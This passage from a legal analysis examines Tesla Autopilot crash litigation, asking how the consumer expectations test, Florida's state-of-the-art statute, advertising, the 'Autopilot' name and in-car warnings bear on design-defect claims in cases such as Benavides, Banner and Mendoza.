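The test's wording favours the plaintiffs' approach because it concerns how safely a product performs and does not mention its features. The drivers in *Soule*'s examples expect their brakes to work without having expectations about any particular part, and the jurors in *Trejo* could judge a car's roof without knowing how it was engineered. Many people would have a view on whether a car should steer itself off the end of a road, even though hardly anyone buying a car in 2019 had one on geofencing.

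The plaintiffs' version of the expectation is too broad, because a usable expectation has to describe a result in a particular situation. Every driver-assistance system fails to prevent some crashes caused by careless drivers, so an expectation of protection from carelessness would make nearly all such systems defective. Bloom noted that Florida does not treat manufacturers as insurers against every foreseeable accident. The California court in *Harcourt* similarly refused to let surprise alone establish a defect.

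| Alleged defect | Tesla's question | A narrower question about results |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Use outside the operational design domain | Would a consumer expect geofencing? | If the car agrees to steer on a road, will it handle the end of that road safely? |
| Weak driver monitoring | Would a consumer expect a camera? | Will the car stop steering for someone who repeatedly ignores its warnings? |
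| No braking or warning | Would a consumer expect braking for objects outside the lane? | Will the car at least sound an alarm before hitting a vehicle it has detected? |

The plaintiffs could still lose on the narrower questions. On the first, Tesla can point to the manual's limits on where to use the steering feature. But the feature still worked outside those limits, and a consumer might reasonably expect a system not to work on roads where it is unsafe. McGee's strikeouts make the second question difficult for Tesla, because most people would expect more than a penalty that is meant to last for the rest of a drive but that a driver can clear by shifting into Park.

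Tesla's argument is strongest on braking, because McGee was pressing the accelerator, and anyone who has used cruise control knows that the pedal overrides it. The company also argued that braking for objects outside the lane would cause false alarms and rear-end collisions. The override argument is weaker against an alarm, which could have sounded without interfering with McGee's acceleration. Tesla replied that NHTSA's tests at the time did not call for warnings about vehicles outside the lane. Most people would say the Tahoe was straight ahead, but an engineer would say it was outside the lane because the lane had ended.

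Tesla also claimed that the car's detection of the Tahoe proved little because it came from "shadow mode", software that collected data for future features and had no connection to the brakes or steering. This is a good response to the charge that Tesla could simply have let the car brake. It is a weaker response to a claim about expectations, because buyers do not know which of a car's programs can control the brakes.

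### Florida's state-of-the-art rule

Tesla tied its account of consumer expectations to a Florida statute, section 768.1257. The statute says that the jury in a design defect case "shall consider the state of the art of scientific and technical knowledge" as it stood when the product was made, not when the injury happened. The rule is meant to stop jurors in a 2025 trial from judging a 2019 car by what cars could do in 2025.

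The statute's wording requires jurors to consider the state of the art but does not require them to find for a maker whose product met it, although Tesla treats the statute as protection for cutting-edge technology. "State of the art" also refers to knowledge, whereas much of Tesla's evidence was about what other companies chose to sell. One Cadillac with geofencing suggests that engineers knew how to build the feature, even if it does not establish an industry custom. Tesla answered that the Cadillac's system was hands-free and built around maps, while Autopilot followed lane markings with cameras and required hands on the wheel.

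The statute helps Tesla more on braking. Tesla relied on tests in which none of the most advanced 2019 cars could have avoided a crash at McGee's speed, and it said the plaintiffs never tried to prove that any car could have. If Tesla is right, a jury could still find that ordinary people expected the car to stop, especially after Musk's remarks, but the statute would require the jury to weigh that expectation against what was technically possible. The Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida, could clarify how much weight each should get.

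### The appeal

Bloom rejected Tesla's post-trial motion in a decision made public on February 20, 2026. She wrote that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments, the Insurance Journal (2026) reported. Tesla had also objected to the admission of Musk's statements, calling them forward-looking remarks that distracted the jury from the technology of the time. That description fits his predictions about human intervention, but not his 2016 account of the radar and brakes.

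Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, where the case is No. 26-10858. Several groups filed supporting briefs on July 9, 2026. *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), joined by three other trade associations, repeats Tesla's argument that ordinary consumers did not expect the three missing features. The Chamber adds that it was well known in 2019 that drivers had to supervise these systems, citing an article on a technology news site and Tesla's own support page. These two sources are weak evidence of common knowledge, and consumers could know that a driver must supervise the car without knowing what it will do if the driver stops supervising.

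The Chamber first quotes the full test, which covers both intended and reasonably foreseeable uses, but later describes a maker's duty as meeting the expectations of ordinary consumers who use a product "as intended". The difference matters because Tesla never intended McGee to search for his phone at 62 mph, but its own records showed him repeatedly ignoring the car's warnings.

The Chamber's policy argument is more persuasive. The plaintiffs contended only that a car with Autopilot needs geofencing and a driver-facing camera, not that every car does. Tesla might therefore have reduced its liability by selling a car with no driver assistance, even if that car was more dangerous. This is a drawback of the consumer expectations test, because people will expect more from a product that does more of the driving. A maker can limit the problem by describing its product modestly, and the risk-utility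 test lets it present evidence of overall safety to the jury.

Florida's attorney general also filed a brief, joined by the attorneys general of Alabama and Georgia. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that they asked the court to throw out the judgment or at least limit the punitive damages to three times Tesla's share of the compensatory damages, which would cut the punitive award from $200 million to about $128 million. According to the Chamber, Bloom had measured the punitive award against the full $129 million in compensatory damages, which put it well within the limit. The Washington Legal Foundation addressed only punitive damages.

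The Chamber's web page on the case still listed the appeal as pending in August 2026. A ruling for Tesla might not address consumer expectations. The judges could find that McGee was the sole cause of the crash, exclude the plaintiffs' experts, or order a new trial over disputed evidence. They could also uphold liability and change only the damages.

### Why a driver who sues has a harder case

Plaintiffs in Autopilot crash cases are often drivers or their families. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) points out that most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the driver, and that a driver assigned McGee's share of fault would collect nothing in most states.

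Comparative fault reduces a plaintiff's damages by his own share of the fault. Most states also bar recovery once that share passes a threshold, usually about half. Suppose a driver and a bystander each suffer $10 million in losses, and a jury puts 67% of the fault on the driver and 33% on the carmaker. The driver recovers nothing from the carmaker in most states and $3.3 million in the others. Under the division of damages in *Benavides*, the bystander recovers $3.3 million from the carmaker and can seek the rest from the driver.

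The design question is the same whether a driver or a bystander sues, because it depends on what an ordinary consumer would expect. But a driver's own conduct and knowledge matter in ways that a bystander's do not. He has seen the messages about keeping his hands on the wheel, and he may have to admit, as McGee did, that he knew driving was his job. Even if a jury agrees with him about what the car should have done, it can still assign him most of the blame.

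In *Molander v. Tesla*, a California state jury found for Tesla in October 2023, deciding by nine votes to three that Micah Lee's Model 3 had no manufacturing defect. The car had left a highway east of Los Angeles in 2019, hit a palm tree and caught fire, killing Lee and seriously injuring two passengers. The plaintiffs said Autopilot had suddenly steered the car off the road. Tesla said Lee had been drinking and that it was unclear whether Autopilot was on.

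The two juries decided different questions. The *Molander* jury rejected a claim that something had gone wrong with the car, so its finding does not show what people expect of Autopilot when it works as designed. In *Benavides*, the judge had dismissed the manufacturing claim before trial, neither side disputed that Autopilot had been steering, and the people hurt had been standing beside a parked car.

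## How far do names, advertising and warnings change what a consumer may expect?

A carmaker's words can help show what ordinary people expect of its cars. The plaintiffs in *Benavides* used Musk's remarks about braking this way, though nobody showed that McGee had heard them. Courts and a California agency have also judged Tesla's names, advertising and warnings under other laws. Those decisions are useful in design cases, but a name can mislead buyers without making the car's design defective.

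### Advertisements the driver never saw

Because the consumer expectations test is objective, an advertisement can be evidence of what ordinary consumers expect even if the driver in the crash never saw it. A misrepresentation claim, by contrast, requires the plaintiff to show that someone relied on the false statement.

Courts have differed on whose reliance counts. Judge Bloom dismissed the misrepresentation claim in *Benavides* because neither victim had relied on anything Tesla said. A California state judge, Rebekah Evenson, took a broader view in a case about Jovani Maldonado, a 15-year-old who died in 2019 when a Tesla on Autopilot hit his family's pickup truck. According to Singleton Schreiber's *Tesla Faces Fraudulent Misrepresentation and Punitive Damages for First Time*, a post from a plaintiffs' law firm, she ruled in March 2025 that a jury could decide whether the Tesla's driver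 had relied on the company's claims. If other courts follow her, bystanders will have less need for a design claim to get advertising before a jury.

*Aubin* is the best authority for using marketing in a design case. The Supreme Court of Florida chose the consumer expectations test there partly because manufacturers shape what people expect. Even the *Restatement (Third)* counts expectations created by advertising as a factor.

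The authority on the other side is less direct. *Soule* bases minimum safety expectations on everyday experience, and hearing a slogan is not experience of a product. A maker can also object that plaintiffs who cannot prove reliance will relabel a false-advertising claim as a design claim. But those plaintiffs would still have to prove that the car performed less safely than people expected and that this caused the injury, so a false claim about the brakes would not support a design claim if the car brakes properly.

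### Did people hear the claims?

Advertising can change what ordinary people expect only if enough of them notice it. A class action over Tesla's "self-driving" claims produced detailed evidence on this point. One plaintiff, Thomas LoSavio, paid $8,000 in early 2017 for two software packages, Enhanced Autopilot and Full Self-Driving. He says he relied on Tesla's claim that its cars had all the hardware they needed to drive themselves, and on Musk's predictions that a Tesla would soon cross the country on its own.

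In August 2025, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California let California buyers of Full Self-Driving sue as a group over Tesla's claim about its cars' hardware (*In re Tesla Advanced Driver Assistance Systems Litigation*, 2025). Under the state's consumer-protection statutes, the test is whether a reasonable consumer would consider a false statement important. Like the consumer expectations test for design defects, this test is objective, but it concerns the decision to buy, the remedy is a refund, and the buyers did not have to show that a car drove dangerously.

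Lin inferred that almost all of these buyers had seen the hardware claim. It was on the website's Autopilot page from October 2016 to August 2024, and Tesla sells its cars directly and avoids traditional advertising. She thought people spending thousands of dollars would have read that page before buying. Tesla replied that only about 14,000 of the more than 11 million people who visited its website in December 2019 opened the page. Lin found this unpersuasive because many visitors were not there to buy the software.

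She refused to draw the same inference about the cross-country prediction. Musk had made it only four times, and one of his tweets had drawn about 300 responses.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, threw out Lin's order on October 16, 2026. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026) reports that the judges found too many individual questions about what each buyer had seen. They did not decide whether Tesla's claims were false, and the lawsuit continues. The drivers have asked the full court to review the ruling, according to Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class*.

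The ruling does not stop plaintiffs from using advertising in a design case, where they do not have to prove what each buyer saw. But if judges will not assume that people who paid thousands of dollars for self-driving software had read the main claim about it, jurors should hesitate to assume that the general public knew of it. Lin's treatment of the tweets is a sensible model for design cases. Although Musk had more than 200 million followers, Lin still looked for evidence that people had noticed these particular posts.

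### What the name "Autopilot" implies

Names reach far more people than web pages do. Every buyer of a Tesla learns the word "Autopilot", and so do many people who never buy one. But a single word gives only a vague idea of what the car will do.

*Mendoza v. Tesla, Inc.* (2025), heard in federal court in Northern California, concerned a fatal crash in a 2014 Model S. Tesla asked Judge Vince Chhabria to reject the misrepresentation claims on the pleadings, when a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' allegations are true. He refused, finding the name "Autopilot" "plausibly misleading". The plaintiffs had alleged that Tesla employees worried about the name and that German regulators had asked the company to change it.

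Chhabria also thought that some of Musk's statements could support a claim, including one from 2016 that Autopilot was "probably better" than a human driver. Musk made that statement about two years after Tesla built the car, but an owner could reasonably think that newer claims applied to an older car because Tesla can update its cars' software remotely. Predictions normally cannot be fraudulent, but Chhabria made an exception for Musk's predictions about how soon Tesla's cars would drive themselves, because consumers might reasonably trust the head of a major carmaker to know.

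The plaintiffs had linked only the name to Mendoza himself. To use any other statement later in the case, they would have needed evidence that he relied on it. Tesla settled in September 2026 (Carscoops, *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death*, 2026), so no jury decided whether the name had misled him.

Chhabria's point about software updates also matters for design cases. Buyers of most products form their expectations before they pay, but a Tesla owner may expect more of the same car each year, especially if the company keeps announcing improvements. Chhabria also warned that how misleading a statement was would depend on when Musk made it, because the technology was changing quickly. Jurors deciding what people expected of a car at the time of a crash would have to be equally careful about dates.

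California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses carmakers and dealers, went further than Chhabria by reaching a final decision on the names. In its 2023 accusation, it objected to "Autopilot", "Full Self-Driving Capability" and a statement that the system could make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". The DMV announced in *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) that it had adopted an administrative judge's conclusion that both names were misleading. The judge wrote that Tesla's naming followed a tradition of "intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers", as quoted in Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30-day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026).

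The judge had proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days, but the DMV instead gave the company 60 days to fix its use of "Autopilot". Tesla removed the word from its California marketing and avoided suspension, according to California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026). It had already renamed the other product "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". Tesla is also suing to overturn the finding, according to Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse 'Full Self-Driving' false advertising ruling*.

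The DMV applied advertising law, so its decision does not establish how a Tesla should brake or monitor its driver. A plaintiff could still argue that if the name implies the car drives itself, it also implies the car will stop for a parked vehicle, because stopping is part of driving. The maker's best answer is that airline pilots stay at the controls while their autopilot is on. How persuasive that is depends on how much ordinary people know about flying.

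### What drivers believe

*Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) summarises a study by NHTSA, the federal safety regulator, of how people behaved while using Tesla's Autopilot. NHTSA reviewed 956 reported crashes and set aside 489, mostly because the data were insufficient, another vehicle was at fault or Autopilot was not in use. In 211 of the remaining 467, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to respond to.

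NHTSA concluded that Autopilot's weak driver monitoring, combined with how much of the driving it took over, had created a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do. Foreseeable misuse apparently played a role in at least 13 fatal crashes. Tesla recalled every car with Autopilot in December 2023 to improve the system's warnings, and NHTSA then opened a second inquiry into whether the recall had worked.

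This is strong evidence for plaintiffs, because a regulator found that drivers' expectations did not match the system's performance. The evidence about the name is weaker, because the investigators attributed drivers' confidence to how much control Autopilot had and how easily drivers could switch it on, and their closing summary does not discuss the effect of the word "Autopilot". An owner whose car has steered and braked well for months may trust the system whatever it is called. Such expectations also fit *Soule* better than expectations from advertising, because they come from everyday use.

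Crash reports cannot show how common these beliefs are. The investigation covered about two million cars, and drivers who crash may be more trusting than the rest. Learning what ordinary consumers expect requires asking a representative group of them, and the parties in these lawsuits did little of that. LoSavio's marketing expert had not surveyed consumers when Lin ruled, and the evidence in *Benavides* about consumers' beliefs was also thin.

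A more useful survey would describe a specific situation, such as a car on Autopilot approaching a parked truck while the driver looks away, and ask people what they think the car will do. Half the respondents could read "Autopilot" and the other half "lane and speed assistance", with everything else identical, so that any difference between the two groups' answers would come from the name. The sample should include people who do not own the car, since pedestrians can be plaintiffs.

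Even that survey would not settle a case. The test defines the ordinary consumer as a reasonable person, and some of the people surveyed may hold unreasonable beliefs. The test also doesn't set a percentage of consumers who must share an expectation. If 40% of people expected the car to brake, each side would argue that the result supported its case. In California, a judge might not let jurors hear about the survey, because experts there generally may not testify about what consumers expect. The survey could still help a plaintiff persuade the judge that people have minimum safety expectations of such a car.

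### Can a warning lower expectations?

Jeremy Banner died in Florida when his Model 3 drove under a semi-trailer crossing the highway. He had switched on Autopilot about ten seconds earlier, with the cruise control set to 69 mph, 14 mph above the speed limit. The car detected no input from him in the last eight seconds, and Autopilot did not brake.

The Florida Fourth District Court of Appeal's opinion in *Tesla, Inc. v. Kim Banner* (2025) lists what Tesla had told the driver. The manual said that the cruise control was not a collision avoidance system, that it could not detect every object, especially above 50 mph, and that he should never depend on it to slow the car enough. Before first using the steering feature, he had to accept a message explaining that Tesla had designed it for highways with a centre divider and no cross-traffic. Each time he switched it on, another message told him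 to keep his hands on the wheel.

A person who had read all of this would expect less of the car. A maker can therefore argue that an ordinary consumer, who is reasonable by definition, expects nothing from the car that the warnings rule out. This argument has some support in comment j to section 402A of the *Restatement (Second)*, under which a product is not defective if it carries a warning and is safe when the user follows that warning.

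Smith and others reply that a warning does not cure a defective design. Under the *Restatement (Third)*, too, a maker that can reasonably design a danger out of a product may not leave much of that danger in place and warn about it instead. People predictably forget or ignore warnings, and the consumer expectations test covers foreseeable misuse. If warnings always lowered expectations, a maker could excuse almost any defect by describing it in the manual, even the brake failure outside the dealership in *Soule*'s example.

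The reply is right as a general rule, but some warnings deserve more weight than others. From "Keep your hands on the wheel", a driver learns what he must do but not what the car will do if he doesn't. McGee accepted that responsibility and still expected the car to stop. The message about cross-traffic was more informative because it described the situation in which Banner died, and he had to accept it before he could use the feature. Tesla's difficulty is that the car still let him turn on the feature on that road, which suggests that the road was suitable.

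The appeal court in *Banner* ruled that Banner's estate could not seek punitive damages, which in Florida require negligence as serious as manslaughter. It reached this decision partly because Tesla had repeatedly warned against misuse and had met industry standards. It added that Tesla was not to blame for leaving out technology that it had never advertised and that did not yet exist. The estate's ordinary claims for strict liability and negligence were not part of the appeal, so the court did not decide how warnings affect a design claim. About five months later the *Benavides* jury, also applying Florida law, did award punitive damages, so warnings have not protected Tesla from them in every case.

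A warning is also more effective when it addresses the same point as the promise. Tesla told Lin that its manuals and contracts made clear that the technology only assisted the driver. She replied that those documents described what the cars could do now, while the hardware claim was about what they would be able to do later, so a buyer could believe both. Bloomberg Government's *Tesla, Elon Musk End Investor Autopilot Accusations on Appeal* (2025) reports that the Ninth Circuit reached the opposite result in a lawsuit by investors in December 2025. Because Tesla had said that its system needed a "fully attentive driver", the judges understood Musk to mean that a driver was safer with the technology than without it. That case was about securities law, and investors may read a company's statements more closely than car buyers do.

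Warnings inside the car, such as messages on a screen, do not change what a pedestrian expects, because she never sees them. If her expectations count, as they do in California, a maker cannot use those warnings to lower them.

### Does this punish promotion instead of design?

Two companies could sell identical cars with identical software, but one might call its system "Autopilot" and the other "Lane Assist". If buyers of the first car expect more, a jury could find its design defective and clear the second. Manufacturers object that this uses a design claim to punish marketing. They can add that other areas of law already deal with misleading promotion, and that each applies a different test.

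| Proceeding | Question | Whose belief matters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *Mendoza* | Did Tesla misrepresent what Autopilot could do? | The driver's, because he had to rely on the statement |
| LoSavio's class action | Would a false claim matter to a reasonable buyer? | A reasonable buyer's, if the class members saw the claim |
| California licensing case | Were the names misleading advertising? | Consumers' in general |
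| *Banner* | Was Tesla's conduct bad enough for punitive damages? | Tesla's, because the issue was what it knew or should have known |
| Design claim under the consumer expectations test | Was the car less safe than people expect? | The ordinary consumer's |

The Los Angeles Times' *Tesla's response to the DMV's false-advertising allegations* (2023) reports that Tesla took the objection further, telling the DMV that the case over its names violated its right to free speech. Quinn Emanuel, the law firm that represented Tesla in *Banner*, complains that plaintiffs seek punitive damages over "aspirational statements" about Autopilot's future. A company that fears liability for every optimistic forecast may tell the public less about technology that could save lives.

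But the name can change how people drive two otherwise identical cars. If it leads some drivers to look away from the road for longer, the car called "Autopilot" will crash more often. A maker that knows this can strengthen the driver monitoring or choose a more modest name. The maker also profits from the expectation, since LoSavio paid thousands of dollars for what he thought the cars would be able to do. When the expectation turns out to be wrong, it is fairer for the company that created it to bear the loss than for a pedestrian who had no part in the sale.

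This reply is convincing for a name that every buyer knows, or for a specific and widely reported claim that the car will brake for obstacles. It is much weaker for a forecast about future software, because people learn little from it about what their car will do today. It also depends on evidence that the promotion changed how people drove, and NHTSA's findings don't rule out that drivers became overconfident simply because the system usually worked. In that case, a plainer name would prevent few crashes, and fewer than better driver monitoring would.
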